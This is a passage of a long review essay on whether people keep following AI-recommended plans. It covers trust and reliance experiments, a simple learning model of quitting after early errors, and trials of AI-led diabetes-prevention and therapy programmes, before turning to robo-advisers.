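People who discussed a problem gained no more in well-being than people who chatted about a hobby. The researchers measured well-being with a single score that combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and work. Immediately after the conversation, the problem group scored slightly lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. By the follow-up, that difference had disappeared and both groups were roughly back to their starting scores. About 6–8% of participants in each condition had crossed the threshold for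 clinically significant depression or anxiety symptoms, and the rates were similar whatever they had talked about.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. The same was true in the control group, where following a tip about a hobby went with at least as large an improvement, so the difference is not good evidence that the advice worked. It looks like the healthy adherer effect again. Perhaps people who already felt more energetic were more willing to try things, or people who answered one question positively tended to answer the others positively too.

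The advice may still have helped. A broad well-being score may miss a narrow benefit, such as a better-prepared job application, and many plans, like starting to exercise, take longer than three weeks to pay off. But the trial does rule out a large, quick gain in general well-being compared with a pleasant chat.

### Personal information

Personal information raised the share of people who followed the advice by only 4.1 percentage points, or about one extra person in every 24. The plausible range runs from almost nothing to eight points. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger with real chatbots, which may remember hundreds of conversations. The difference between the versions in the trial was certainly mild, because even those without personal information received the participant's chosen topic and an answer about it, and could gather more during the 20 minutes. The personalised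 versions also received demographic details and questionnaire scores.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that personalisation can at first make people less willing to act on a chatbot's advice. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days, and the analysis covered the 992 who completed the course. One version of the chatbot kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice.

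On the first day, willingness to act was 0.34 points lower with the memory version and 0.39 points lower with the questionnaire version than with the chatbot that kept nothing. Willingness then rose in all three groups, and fastest in the questionnaire group, whose gap had shrunk by about half by the fifth day. The memory group's gap did not reliably close.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built up any rapport. This explanation fits the memory group badly, because on the first day the chatbot had no earlier conversation to remember. It differed from the unpersonalised version only in its instructions for tailoring replies. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may account for the first-day drop. If so, clumsy tailoring put people off, and the information the chatbot had about them mattered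 little. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered it in advance or corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the UK trial. Akbulut and colleagues measured willingness on the same day, while Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later what they had done. People in the UK trial who intended to follow the advice were more likely to report doing so, but we can't calculate from a 0.4-point drop in willingness how many people would fail to act. The topics also differed, since the UK participants brought a problem of their own, while the DeepMind participants received a set theme each day, such as personal boundaries or how they show affection. Background information may be more useful for solving a real problem than for an assigned exercise.

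Akbulut and colleagues directly observed one kind of behaviour. After the last session, participants listed possible uses for a paperclip and could borrow ideas from an AI assistant, which included some physically impossible ones. They stood to lose a bonus if they submitted an impossible idea. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible ideas than the unpersonalised group. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ideas, by about half an idea on average. This mildly reassuring result suggests that familiarity with a chatbot need not make people less critical, but a bad idea for a paperclip is much easier to spot than a bad training plan.

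### Reasons

An adviser can also try to persuade people by explaining its advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday moral dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Trust was again a poor guide to reliance in their first study, where participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI models but changed their judgements just as much in response to either.

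In a later study, participants discussed a dilemma with an AI model that gave good reasons for its recommendation, no reasons, or obviously absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, and absurd reasons appeared to make the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and defer to it if it seems good enough.

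This kind of checking would stop someone from starting a plan whose justification is nonsense. It would protect them much less from a sensible-sounding plan that is wrong for them, such as a running schedule that suits most beginners but not someone with a weak knee. It also gives developers little reason to expect that better explanations alone will get more people to start good plans. However, the experiment measured changes of opinion about dilemmas, and people may examine reasons more closely when the advice requires months of effort.

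## How trust changes as a course goes on

By the second week of a plan, people have seen some of the advice work or fail, so they can judge it by its results. In most studies of how people use this experience, researchers repeat the task that measures how much weight people give advice, and tell participants the right answer after each round.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) started this line of research. According to the summary in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts preferred to leave the task to another person, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform both that person and themselves.

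Losing some trust after an error is reasonable, since the error is evidence that the adviser is worse than it seemed. These participants went wrong by turning to forecasters who did worse. Someone on a long plan would make the same mistake by dropping a good diet after one bad week and going back to eating habits that were consistently worse for them.

### Days with an inaccurate adviser

A single laboratory session can't show how long a drop in trust lasts. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres (2022) had 401 people make financial predictions for 18 days in their everyday surroundings, with advice from either an algorithm or a person. When the advice was inaccurate, participants used the algorithm's advice less than the person's across the whole period. This penalty was strong at first but tended to fade, following a logarithmic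 curve. On such a curve, the penalty changes as much between day 1 and day 2 as between day 9 and day 18.

Using bad advice less is calibrated reliance, so these participants weren't wrong to rely less on the algorithm. Oddly, they were more lenient with a person whose advice was just as bad. They probably relied too much on the person rather than too little on the algorithm.

Chacon, Reyes and Kausel (2025) later compared engineers with other people in *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* They asked 427 participants to predict exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days. Engineers' use of inaccurate algorithms fell significantly as the days went by. In their earlier study, by contrast, the penalty had faded with time.

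The trend among engineers depended on where the advice came from. A better eye for repeated forecast errors seems unlikely to explain this, because it should have turned them against an inaccurate human adviser too. They may hold algorithms to a higher standard because they know what a well-built one can do. Whatever the reason, experience doesn't change everyone's reliance in the same direction.

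### One bad forecast from a good adviser

Someone who starts a sound plan is more likely to have an adviser that is usually right but makes an early mistake. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller created this situation in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023). Their 87 British participants played the manager of a flood-protection organisation for ten rounds. In each round they predicted a river's level, saw a forecast, could revise their prediction, and then learned the actual level. They lost money for every centimetre by which their sandbag wall was too high or too low.

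About half the participants thought the forecasts came from an algorithm and the rest thought they came from a human expert, though both groups saw the same numbers. The first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost players 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

People responded to the loss in much the same way whether their adviser was the algorithm or the expert. Between the first and second rounds, the change in weight on advice differed by less than 0.01 between the two groups. The experiment was small, though, and a true difference of 0.25 in either direction would also fit the data. Over the next eight rounds, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's, or by 0.32 more after adjusting for what participants had expected of their adviser at the start. The evidence for this faster recovery is also fairly weak, since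 the 0.28 difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A common explanation of algorithm aversion is that people expect near-perfection from a machine and are more disappointed when it fails. Leffrang and colleagues found no obvious difference between the two groups' initial expectations, which may be why they found no extra disappointment. Participants were also shown the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they could see that the first forecast was unusual. People following a chatbot's training plan rarely have a record like that.

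Researchers still disagree about how people first react to an error. Gill and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which a round of poor advice reduced the weight people gave an algorithm's advice much more than the weight they gave a person's. They also cite several studies in which people came to rely more on an algorithm as they saw it make accurate predictions.

### Fifty rounds of rock–paper–scissors

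In their own experiment, Gill and colleagues tracked how each result affected the next decision. They had 88 people play 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against human opponents, with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. Players made a provisional choice, saw the recommendation, and then kept their choice or switched. After each round they could work out how both options would have done.

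Players rejected about half of the advice that contradicted their first choice. The table shows how often they rejected such advice in the following round.

| In the previous round, the player | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 15.5% | 27.5% | 37.1% |
| Rejected the advice | 79.0% | 79.4% | 58.0% |

Results mattered, but the player's previous decision mattered more. After a loss, players who had rejected the advice were more likely to reject it next time than players who had followed it. This is partly because stubborn players account for much of the bottom row. But when the researchers compared decisions by the same player, winning or drawing after rejecting advice still made another rejection more likely, and a draw did so as much as a win. Players apparently reconsidered only after they had rejected the advice and lost.

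Players who followed the advice and lost were reliably put off it only when their own first choice would have won. People seem to find it particularly annoying to be talked out of the right answer. A dieter who, on advice, swaps a routine that was working for one that isn't may react the same way.

In this game, early good advice affected later trust at least as much as early errors did. The more winning recommendations players saw in the first five rounds, the less they rejected advice later (a correlation of −0.29). The correlation between early losing recommendations and later rejection was 0.14, small enough to be due to chance. When recommendations were counted over the first 25 rounds instead, the two correlations were about equally strong.

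Players also came to differ more in how often they rejected advice as the game went on. The half who rejected it less often did so in 19.8% of rounds and beat their opponents on average, while the other half rejected it in 50.9% of rounds and did worse than their opponents. The algorithm's advantage was too small for the second group to learn from experience that its advice was worth taking. Always accepting the advice raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%, or about two extra wins in 50 rounds, while luck alone commonly changes the total by three. Similarly, nobody can tell from a few weeks of their own results that a diet or savings plan is slightly better than another.

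Gill and colleagues cite field studies in which store managers kept their initial attitude to an algorithm even after it had produced good results, while patients with diabetes relied more on algorithmic advice after making mistakes of their own. People weigh their trust in the adviser against how well they think they would manage alone.

### Ten months of ordinary use

None of these experiments lasted longer than 18 days. A survey of more than 1,000 Americans, repeated six times over ten months, found that people became less willing to hand tasks to AI systems or share information with them. Willingness fell most for personal tasks and stayed fairly stable for professional writing. WRKdefined, a podcast network, published a summary of the results but didn't include the size of the overall decline.

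The design matches that of *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, a project at Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM). According to IWM, the project's six waves ran from September 2024 to July 2025. The panel shrank from 1,007 people in the first wave to 434 in the last, so comparisons of averages have to account for who left. If the keenest AI users were the most likely to keep answering, willingness in the whole group may have fallen further than it appears.

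The summary interprets the decline as calibration, meaning that people learned what AI was good for. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence that they stopped using AI for the tasks it did badly. They may have had other reasons for stopping. Someone who used a chatbot to write a birthday message might decide never to do it again because the message felt insincere, even if it was well written.

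Trust was among the factors correlated with willingness to delegate. *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* reports the same correlation in a survey of 1,007 people, apparently the panel's first wave. But a correlation at one point in time doesn't establish that falling trust caused the later decline.

Willingness to act on a chatbot's advice can go up over shorter periods, as it did in the five-day Google DeepMind study of relationship advice. Akbulut and colleagues attribute several of the changes, including in how competent and useful the chatbot seemed, more to repeated exposure than to personalisation. But they excluded anyone who missed a daily session, so the results leave out people who lost patience with the chatbot and quit. Being willing to act on today's advice is also different from being willing to hand over a task. The two studies can both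 be right, and neither measured how long people kept to a plan.

### Errors at the start and errors later

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) tested the effect of the timing of mistakes in two experiments. A substantial error caused a large and lasting fall in reliance when people had just begun using an algorithm, but a smaller, short-lived one after extended use. Timing made no difference when users had more control over how they used the predictions.

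A lasting fall in trust is hard to reconcile with the flood game, in which trust recovered after an error in the first round. Differences in what participants knew about the adviser's record might explain the conflicting results. Someone who can see 34 earlier forecasts has in a sense already used the adviser for a while, so the first error they experience is not really an early one.

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) varied the order of good and bad advice across three sessions, each two days apart. Their 201 participants looked for housing on a mock website. Each task offered 12 homes, only one of which met all the requirements. Participants could search by hand or ask an automated assistant for a suggestion. Within a session, the suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect, and eight groups covered every possible sequence.

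Among the groups with one good session, average trust was higher when the good session came first than when it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues interpret this as an effect of first impressions, but part of the difference could come from averaging trust over all three sessions. If trust were just the share of sessions so far that had gone well, both groups would finish at 33%, but the group whose good session came first would average 61% (100%, 50% and 33%), while the group whose good session came last would average 11% (0%, 0% and 33%).

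The results from the groups with two good sessions and one bad one are also evidence against a lasting first impression. Average trust in these groups did not differ reliably with the order of the sessions, and when the bad session came first, trust rose after each of the two good ones.

People's behaviour changed faster than their trust. In the group that got two sessions of bad advice and then one of good advice, at most 12% of those who looked at a suggestion submitted it in any task of the first two sessions. In the third session, 67% did so in the first task and 73% in the second. When two good sessions came before a bad one, the share fell from 71% to 11%. Participants could adjust this quickly because they could open the listing and check the rent. Few plans can be checked so quickly. For example, the only way to check a twelve-week exercise programme is to do much of it.

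Bad advice also made people less likely to consult the assistant. In the group that never got a correct suggestion, 54% consulted it in the first task and 29% in the last. If the assistant had improved in a fourth session, most of them might not have noticed, because they weren't consulting it.

### Why the same error does more damage early

A simple model of learning shows how an early error can end a good plan even if the person reasons sensibly. It represents a belief about how often an adviser is right with a Beta distribution, whose two numbers work like counts of good and bad advice. Someone who starts at Beta(4, 1) behaves as if they had already seen four good recommendations and one bad one, so they expect the adviser to be right 4 ÷ 5 = 80% of the time. Each success adds one to the first number and each error adds one to the second:

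expected accuracy = (4 + successes) ÷ (5 + successes + errors)

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the adviser makes exactly one error, and the person quits if their expectation falls below 0.70. The table compares an error at the first step with an error at the last.

| | Error at step 1 | Error at step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After step 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| After step 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
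| After step 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| After step 19 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| After step 20 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If the person sees all 20 steps, 19 successes and one error give an expectation of 0.92 in any order. But an error at step 1 lowers the expectation to 0.67, which is below the threshold, so the person quits and never reaches the later steps in the left-hand column. An error after 19 successes only lowers it from 0.96 to 0.92, so they carry on.

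In this example, the early error does more damage only because the person has less evidence to set against it and because quitting is final. The person has no special dislike of algorithms and doesn't give first impressions extra weight. One success before the error would have kept the expectation at 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71, enough to continue.

So some people quit because of bad luck. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, about 14% of people with this starting belief and threshold will quit within 20 steps. Most of them, 10% of the total, will quit at the first step.

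An error also lowers trust less when the starting belief is stronger. Someone who starts at Beta(32, 8) also expects 80% accuracy, but holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen 40 earlier results instead of five. An error at step 1 lowers their expectation only to 78%. Something like this may have happened in the flood game, where participants could see the adviser's past results.

Strong trust also makes people slow to leave when a plan goes bad. After 19 successes, the adviser in the example would have to be wrong nine times in a row before the person's expectation fell below 0.70. That is a long time to keep following advice that has become harmful, for instance because the person's health has changed. The same way of learning therefore leads people to abandon plans early on and to follow bad advice for too long later.

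The model doesn't fully explain the experiments. It predicts that people who keep seeing an algorithm's forecasts will eventually get over an early error, so a lasting fall in reliance suggests that they either stopped paying attention or gave the first error extra weight.

### What a quitter never finds out

Someone who quits after the first step keeps their expectation of 0.67 indefinitely. The adviser may have been right 19 times out of 20, but this person saw only the one time it was wrong. They may tell friends that the app doesn't work, and they will have no experience of their own that shows otherwise.

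De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a related problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*. A person supervises a machine through a series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and learns whether the machine was right only when they act. A doctor who doesn't take the biopsy, for example, doesn't learn from that case whether the patient had cancer. Under some conditions, the supervisor never works out whether the machine's judgment is better than their own, and keeps overruling it at times without ignoring it completely. The supervisor may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't.

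Their supervisor at least keeps getting new cases. A person who gives up a plan usually doesn't, so the missing feedback is more complete.

In most of the experiments on repeated advice, people could see how good the advice was even when they rejected it. In the flood game, players who ignored the forecast still saw the river's actual level, and the rock–paper–scissors players could see whether the rejected advice would have won. But someone who abandons a strength programme in week two doesn't see how strong they would have been in week twelve. The encouraging results on recovery of trust therefore probably don't apply to people who have already quit.

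People who continue have an advantage over those who stop, because they can still discover that they were wrong. But the advantage is small when they can't see the benefit, as with blood-pressure tablets.

People should therefore usually be more patient at the start of a plan than near the end. They can apply what they learn from an early step to all the remaining steps, but what they learn at step 19 of 20 helps with only one more decision. A fixed threshold of 0.70 does not reflect this difference. The argument fails if the next step could cause serious harm, such as an allergic reaction to a drug, because the risk then outweighs the value of what they would learn.

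### When the side effects come first

The errors in the forecasting experiments were real, but with many plans the early bad signs are only difficulties that come before the benefits. People who count each unpleasant week as a failure of the advice will quit many good plans.

Suppose someone starts at Beta(4, 1) and has three weeks of nausea on a drug that starts working in week four. If they count every bad week as an error, their expectation falls from 0.80 to 0.67, then 0.57, then 0.50. If they continue anyway, they need six good weeks to get back above 0.70. With the threshold from the earlier example, they would have quit in the first week.

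How much the nausea should lower their confidence depends on whether it is more common with the wrong drug than with the right one. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the drug suits them. If 60% of people get nausea whether or not the drug suits them, then feeling sick says nothing about it and the estimate should stay at 80%. If nausea affects 60% of those it suits and 90% of those it doesn't, the estimate should fall to 73%:

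(0.80 × 0.60) ÷ (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.73

Neither answer is close to the 50% that comes from counting bad weeks. Most people don't know these rates, but an adviser might. If the adviser says in advance that the nausea is common and should pass by week four, a patient who feels sick in the first week can see it as a correct prediction rather than a sign of bad advice.

A vague warning such as "It gets worse before it gets better" can do harm because it fits any amount of suffering. A person on a bad plan could hear it every week and never have a reason to stop. A warning that says when things should improve can turn out to be wrong. If nausea that should have eased by week six is as bad as it was in week one, the patient should ask whether to keep taking the drug.

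## Staying with an AI-led health programme

In several recent trials, researchers recorded how many people stayed in health programmes led wholly or partly by an AI system. The programmes lasted weeks or months.

### The diabetes prevention trial

The longest of these trials ran for 12 months per person at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and Reading Hospital in Pennsylvania. Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, enrolled 368 overweight adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes). They randomly referred 183 to an automated app and 185 to a programme run by human coaches.

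Both were versions of the Diabetes Prevention Program, a course of diet, exercise and weight loss. In the original study, intensive coaching cut new cases of diabetes by 58% over three years compared with placebo. In *The Outsized Significance of A New Study of AI in Diabetes Prevention*, Shaywitz (2025) notes that later versions have usually achieved about half that reduction.

The human coaches held live group sessions, weekly at first and then every two to four weeks, mostly by video because of the Covid pandemic. The app came with a wireless scale, and all its coaching was automated. After making the referrals, the researchers did not encourage anyone to take part. Both providers did, and they could contact each person up to five times to sign them up, so the app's sign-up process was not entirely automated.

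The app, Sweetch, relied on reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and favours those that earn a reward. It was not a chatbot, and Mathioudakis states in the slides for a talk, *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (2026), that it used no generative AI or language model. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) describes how the app collected steps, sleep, location and calendar entries from the phone, along with the meals and weights that people logged. It used these to identify a likely obstacle, such as an overfull calendar, and sent a message meant to deal with it. It then registered whether the person acted and adjusted later messages accordingly. People could turn the messages off, but they could not discuss them or explain a problem such as a sore knee.

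| | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Reached the health goal | 31.7% | 31.9% |

The completion rates come from Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). To reach the health goal, people had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, below the diabetes threshold of 6.5%. They also had to lose 5% of their weight, or lose 4% and exercise for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points.

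The success rates were almost identical, but that doesn't establish that the app and the coaches were equally good. The researchers had decided in advance to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out a success rate 15 percentage points below the coaches'. They ruled out a shortfall of more than 8.2 points, so the app met this standard. Fifteen points was a generous margin, because only 32% of people succeeded with coaches, and an app 15 points below that would have just over half the coaches' success rate.

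The trial also had no group without a programme, so nobody knows how many people would have reached the goal anyway. Some probably would have, because a small fall in HbA1c was enough. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (2026), a systematic review by Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, reports that 26.9% of each group achieved the required fall among people whose HbA1c started in the prediabetes range. Only 16.9% of the app group and 20.0% of the human-led group lost 5% of their weight. ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025) relays further cautions from an editorial published with the trial, including that the volunteers were relatively motivated and comfortable with technology.

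### Starting and completing

The app's clearest advantage was in getting people to start. According to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, which reports a 2026 follow-up, the app group typically began after 11 days and the human-led group after 26. The app group spent most of that time waiting for the scale and instructions, which took 8–12 days to arrive. The human-led group had to wait for a new series of sessions. That wait could be longer in ordinary care, because the researchers paused enrolment whenever no human-led group was due to start within 30 days.

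The completion rates are harder to compare, because completion meant different things in the two groups. People with human coaches had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months and stay in the programme for at least nine months. People with the app had to use it in at least eight weeks of the first six months and still be using it nine months after installing it. Opening an app at any time in a week is easier than turning up to a session at a fixed time, so the definitions may account for part of the gap.

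About half of the difference in completion arose because more people started the app programme. Among those who started, 117 of 171 (68%) completed the app programme and 93 of 153 (61%) completed the human-led one. If as many people had started the human-led programme as the app programme, and 61% of them had still completed it, its completion rate would have been 57% instead of 50%. The remaining difference, between 68% and 61%, is small enough to be due to chance. So there is good evidence that the app got more people to start, but only weak evidence that it helped them keep going.

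Shaywitz points out that the coaches did slightly better among people who started the programme. Assuming nobody met the goal without starting, 39% of those who started with a coach succeeded, compared with 34% of those who started with the app. But people who waited nearly four weeks and then fitted live sessions into their schedule may have been more motivated from the start. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable only when everyone referred is counted.

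### Preferring a coach but using the app

People completed the app programme at least as often as the human-led one, even though they liked it less. In the follow-up that EMJ reports, participants filled in a 30-item questionnaire about their programme. The human-led programme scored higher in every area, and its lowest score was above the app's highest. At 12 months, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-led group would have preferred the app.

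This may be partly due to people being drawn to the option they hadn't tried. Still, more people wanted to switch to a coach than away from one, and the questionnaire scores also favoured coaches.

The researchers think convenience explains why people used the app anyway. They could open it the day after ignoring it, whereas anyone who missed a session had to wait for the next one. The graduate students who turned to AI at 2 a.m., despite thinking it error-prone, did so for much the same reason.

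Liking an adviser may still affect how long people stay. The two programmes differed in many other ways, and within each group the people who liked their programme may well have stayed longer than those who didn't. Researchers could check by asking people in the first month what they think of their programme and then seeing who leaves. An opinion given at month 12 is less useful, because quitting may have changed it.

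The app also did not converse with its users. A summary of Mathioudakis's talk, Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds April 3, 2026* (2026), suggests that language models could supply some of the trust and human connection that automated programmes lack. Mathioudakis lists adding a language model to Sweetch as one future direction. The trial gives little reason to assume that people would stay with such an app longer, though they might like it more.

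It isn't clear how much the AI contributed even in the existing app. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 128 app users at the end of the year. Half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, but only 29% said the same of the personalised messages, the main use of AI. Ekwunife and colleagues also describe a non-randomised study of 1,048 adults in rural India, in which AI-personalised messages did no better than fixed ones at changing weight or exercise. The app may have worked mainly by getting people to weigh themselves and keep a record.

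### Did using the app more make people healthier?

Lalani and colleagues also examined how often people opened the app over 11 months. They included 151 of the 183 people in the app group, leaving out those without 12-month results and those who had started medicines that could affect those results. The median person opened the app on 98 of 330 days, or about two days a week. A quarter used it on 34 days or fewer, and another quarter on 232 or more. Older people used it more, contrary to a common assumption about digital health. The median age was 65 in the third who used it most and 52 in the third who used it least.

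The third of participants who used the programme most had 2.59 times the odds of reaching the health goal compared with the third who used it least. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that the top third were 2.59 times as likely to succeed. If 25% of the bottom third succeeded, about 46% of the top third did. The estimate is very imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 6.01, which in the same example would put the top third's success rate between 27% and 67%.

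Lalani and colleagues acknowledge that this association doesn't prove that using the app caused success. People organised enough to open an app on 200 days may also be organised enough to plan their meals, which is the healthy adherer effect again. Success could also lead people to use the app more. Someone who loses weight in the first month may keep opening the app because it's pleasant to see the loss on a graph, while someone who has gained weight may prefer not to look. An additional analysis that adjusted for body mass index, HbA1c and exercise at the start gave similar results, but it doesn't rule out differences in motivation or the effect of early success.

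Days of use also measure contact with the adviser, not adherence to the plan. A person may read a message on the phone's lock screen and go for a walk without opening the app. Another may learn a routine in three months, delete the app and keep walking for years, but the records would show them as a dropout.

Ekwunife and colleagues provisionally treat engagement and effectiveness as separate matters because, in the trial as a whole, more of the app group completed their programme but no more of them reached the health goal. This is a sensible warning to companies that advertise engagement figures, but the result is weak evidence that engagement has no benefit, because the trial was too small to detect the benefit one would expect. Suppose completing a programme raises a person's chance of success from 25% to 46%. With about 14 more completers per 100 people, the app would produce only about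 three more successes per 100, a difference too small for the trial to distinguish from chance. A more direct test would be to encourage a randomly chosen half of an app's users to open it more often, then compare the two halves.

### A voice assistant for insulin

In a much smaller trial in 2023, Nayak and colleagues tested a voice assistant with 32 adults who had type 2 diabetes and needed to start or adjust a long-acting insulin. Adherence was 83% with the assistant and 50% with ordinary care. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, reports that people using the assistant reached their best dose in 15 days, while those whose clinicians adjusted the dose in the usual way took more than 56. It also reports that blood sugar was under control in 81.3% of the assistant group (13 of 16 people) and 25.0% of the other group (four of 16).

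Clinicians had set the rules for raising or lowering the dose, and the AI assistant applied them. The trial is therefore evidence that an AI can help people carry out a doctor's plan, but it provides little evidence about whether they would follow a plan devised by the AI.

People adjusting insulin also get unusually quick feedback, because a blood-sugar reading can show within days whether a new dose is working. They don't face the long early stretch of effort without visible results that leads people to give up diets. The trial was also too short to show whether participants would still be following the assistant's advice a year later.

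### AI in digital therapy

Dropout is particularly high in self-guided therapy programmes, and a Japanese trial tested whether AI feedback reduces it. Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, randomly assigned 1,187 adults, most with mild symptoms of depression, to one of two therapy programmes or a waiting list. Both programmes consisted of six weekly sessions without a therapist, in which people watched a video and then worked through their negative thoughts in a written exercise. The programmes differed only in how they replied to what people wrote. The AI version responded with sympathy and suggestions, while the other gave neutral replies such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that the programme used the latest technology.

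Only about half of the people in each programme did an exercise in the first week. By week six, participation had fallen to just over 40% with AI feedback and around 30% without it. In the AI group, 47.5% attended at least three of the six sessions, compared with 39.8% in the other group, a difference of about one person in 13.

The feedback did not make people less depressed. Average depression scores were similar in the two programmes, and neither was reliably better than the waiting list. There is little to gain from keeping people longer in a programme that has little effect.

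So and colleagues suggest that sympathy was the key factor. People who received a sympathetic reply in the first week had about ten times the odds of doing the exercises in later weeks. But nobody could get such a reply without doing an exercise, and about half of the participants did none that week. The tenfold difference is therefore partly between people who had started and people who hadn't. The randomised comparison of the two programmes is much better evidence, and it shows a modest effect.

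The technology was also old by the time the results came out. The trial's ethics approval, numbered 20150807, appears to date from 2015, long before modern chatbots. The software compared what people wrote with a store of earlier entries, and couldn't hold an open-ended conversation.

A more recent chatbot kept a larger share of its users. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai combined guided exercises with free conversation, and clinicians reviewed messages that the software flagged as signs of acute distress. Every student in the chatbot group counted as active in week 1, compared with 83% in week 4, 72% in week 8 and 61% in week 12. On average, students used Kai three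 days a week.

Anxiety fell slightly in the chatbot group and rose in the other two, so these students were probably right to continue. But group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so it was easy to outperform. Students who sent more messages improved more, but this has the same possible explanations as the link between app use and weight loss.

Of the students in group therapy, 71.9% attended at least 10 of the 12 sessions. This is a stricter standard than being active in the final week, so the human-led groups probably kept students at least as well as the chatbot did. But 75.7% of chatbot users wanted to continue after the trial, compared with 58.4% of the therapy group. In the diabetes trial, people preferred the human programme but completed the app more often. How much people say they like an adviser is evidently a poor predictor of which programme will keep more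 of them.

People are not necessarily more likely to finish a programme with a chatbot built for therapy than with a general-purpose one. In a trial comparing a therapy app with ChatGPT, 39% of the app's users finished all their sessions, against 62% of ChatGPT users. The difference would favour ChatGPT only if its sessions were at least as helpful, which completion rates don't measure.

### The older record of dropout

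About a third to a half of participants dropped out of earlier self-guided therapy programmes, according to reviews that So and colleagues cite. Kai lost 39% over 12 weeks, which is within that range. The Japanese programme did worse even with AI feedback, as more than half of the group that received it attended fewer than three sessions. The year-long diabetes app programme lost 36% of the people referred to it, including those who never started, which is a good result for its length.

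Records from apps outside trials can look very different. Ekwunife and colleagues describe a study of 3,933 users of Lark, another AI coaching app for diabetes prevention. The company's employees conducted the study. Only 414 users (10.5%) supplied a weight at 12 months, and they had lost 4.1% of their weight on average. The other 89.5% had not necessarily quit, since people can stop reporting their weight without giving up a diet. But if those who did not report lost nothing on average, the average loss across all users was only 0.4%.

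People probably stay with a programme longer in a trial than in ordinary use. Trial participants have already volunteered for a year of measurements. In the diabetes trial, 82.7% of those referred to human coaches started, whereas Abusamaan and colleagues put usual participation among people referred to such programmes at about 35%. The volunteers could also earn up to $240 for attending study visits and wearing an activity monitor, though not for using the app. People who know that a researcher will weigh them at six and twelve months also have a reason to keep going that most app users lack.

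## Keeping to AI-recommended savings and investment plans

A savings app can move the user's money itself, while a health app has to rely on the user to exercise. Automated investment services, known as robo-advisers, ask about a client's goals and tolerance for risk and then choose a mix of funds. Many also buy and sell over the years to maintain that mix, so a client may follow the plan perfectly for a decade without doing anything.

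Feedback is different too, because savers can see a loss on the day it happens but learn very little from it. Suppose a sound fund's annual returns are normally distributed, with an average of 6% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The fund loses money in about 34% of years, and someone who checks every trading day sees a fall on about 49% of days.

It is even harder to tell from results whether another plan would have done better. Suppose one plan beats another by an average of two percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of ten points. The average gap would reach twice its standard error only after (2 × 10 ÷ 2)² = 100 years. Savers therefore have to judge a plan mostly by what they can know in advance, such as its fees, how widely it spreads their money, and how soon they will need the money.

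### Following part of a recommendation

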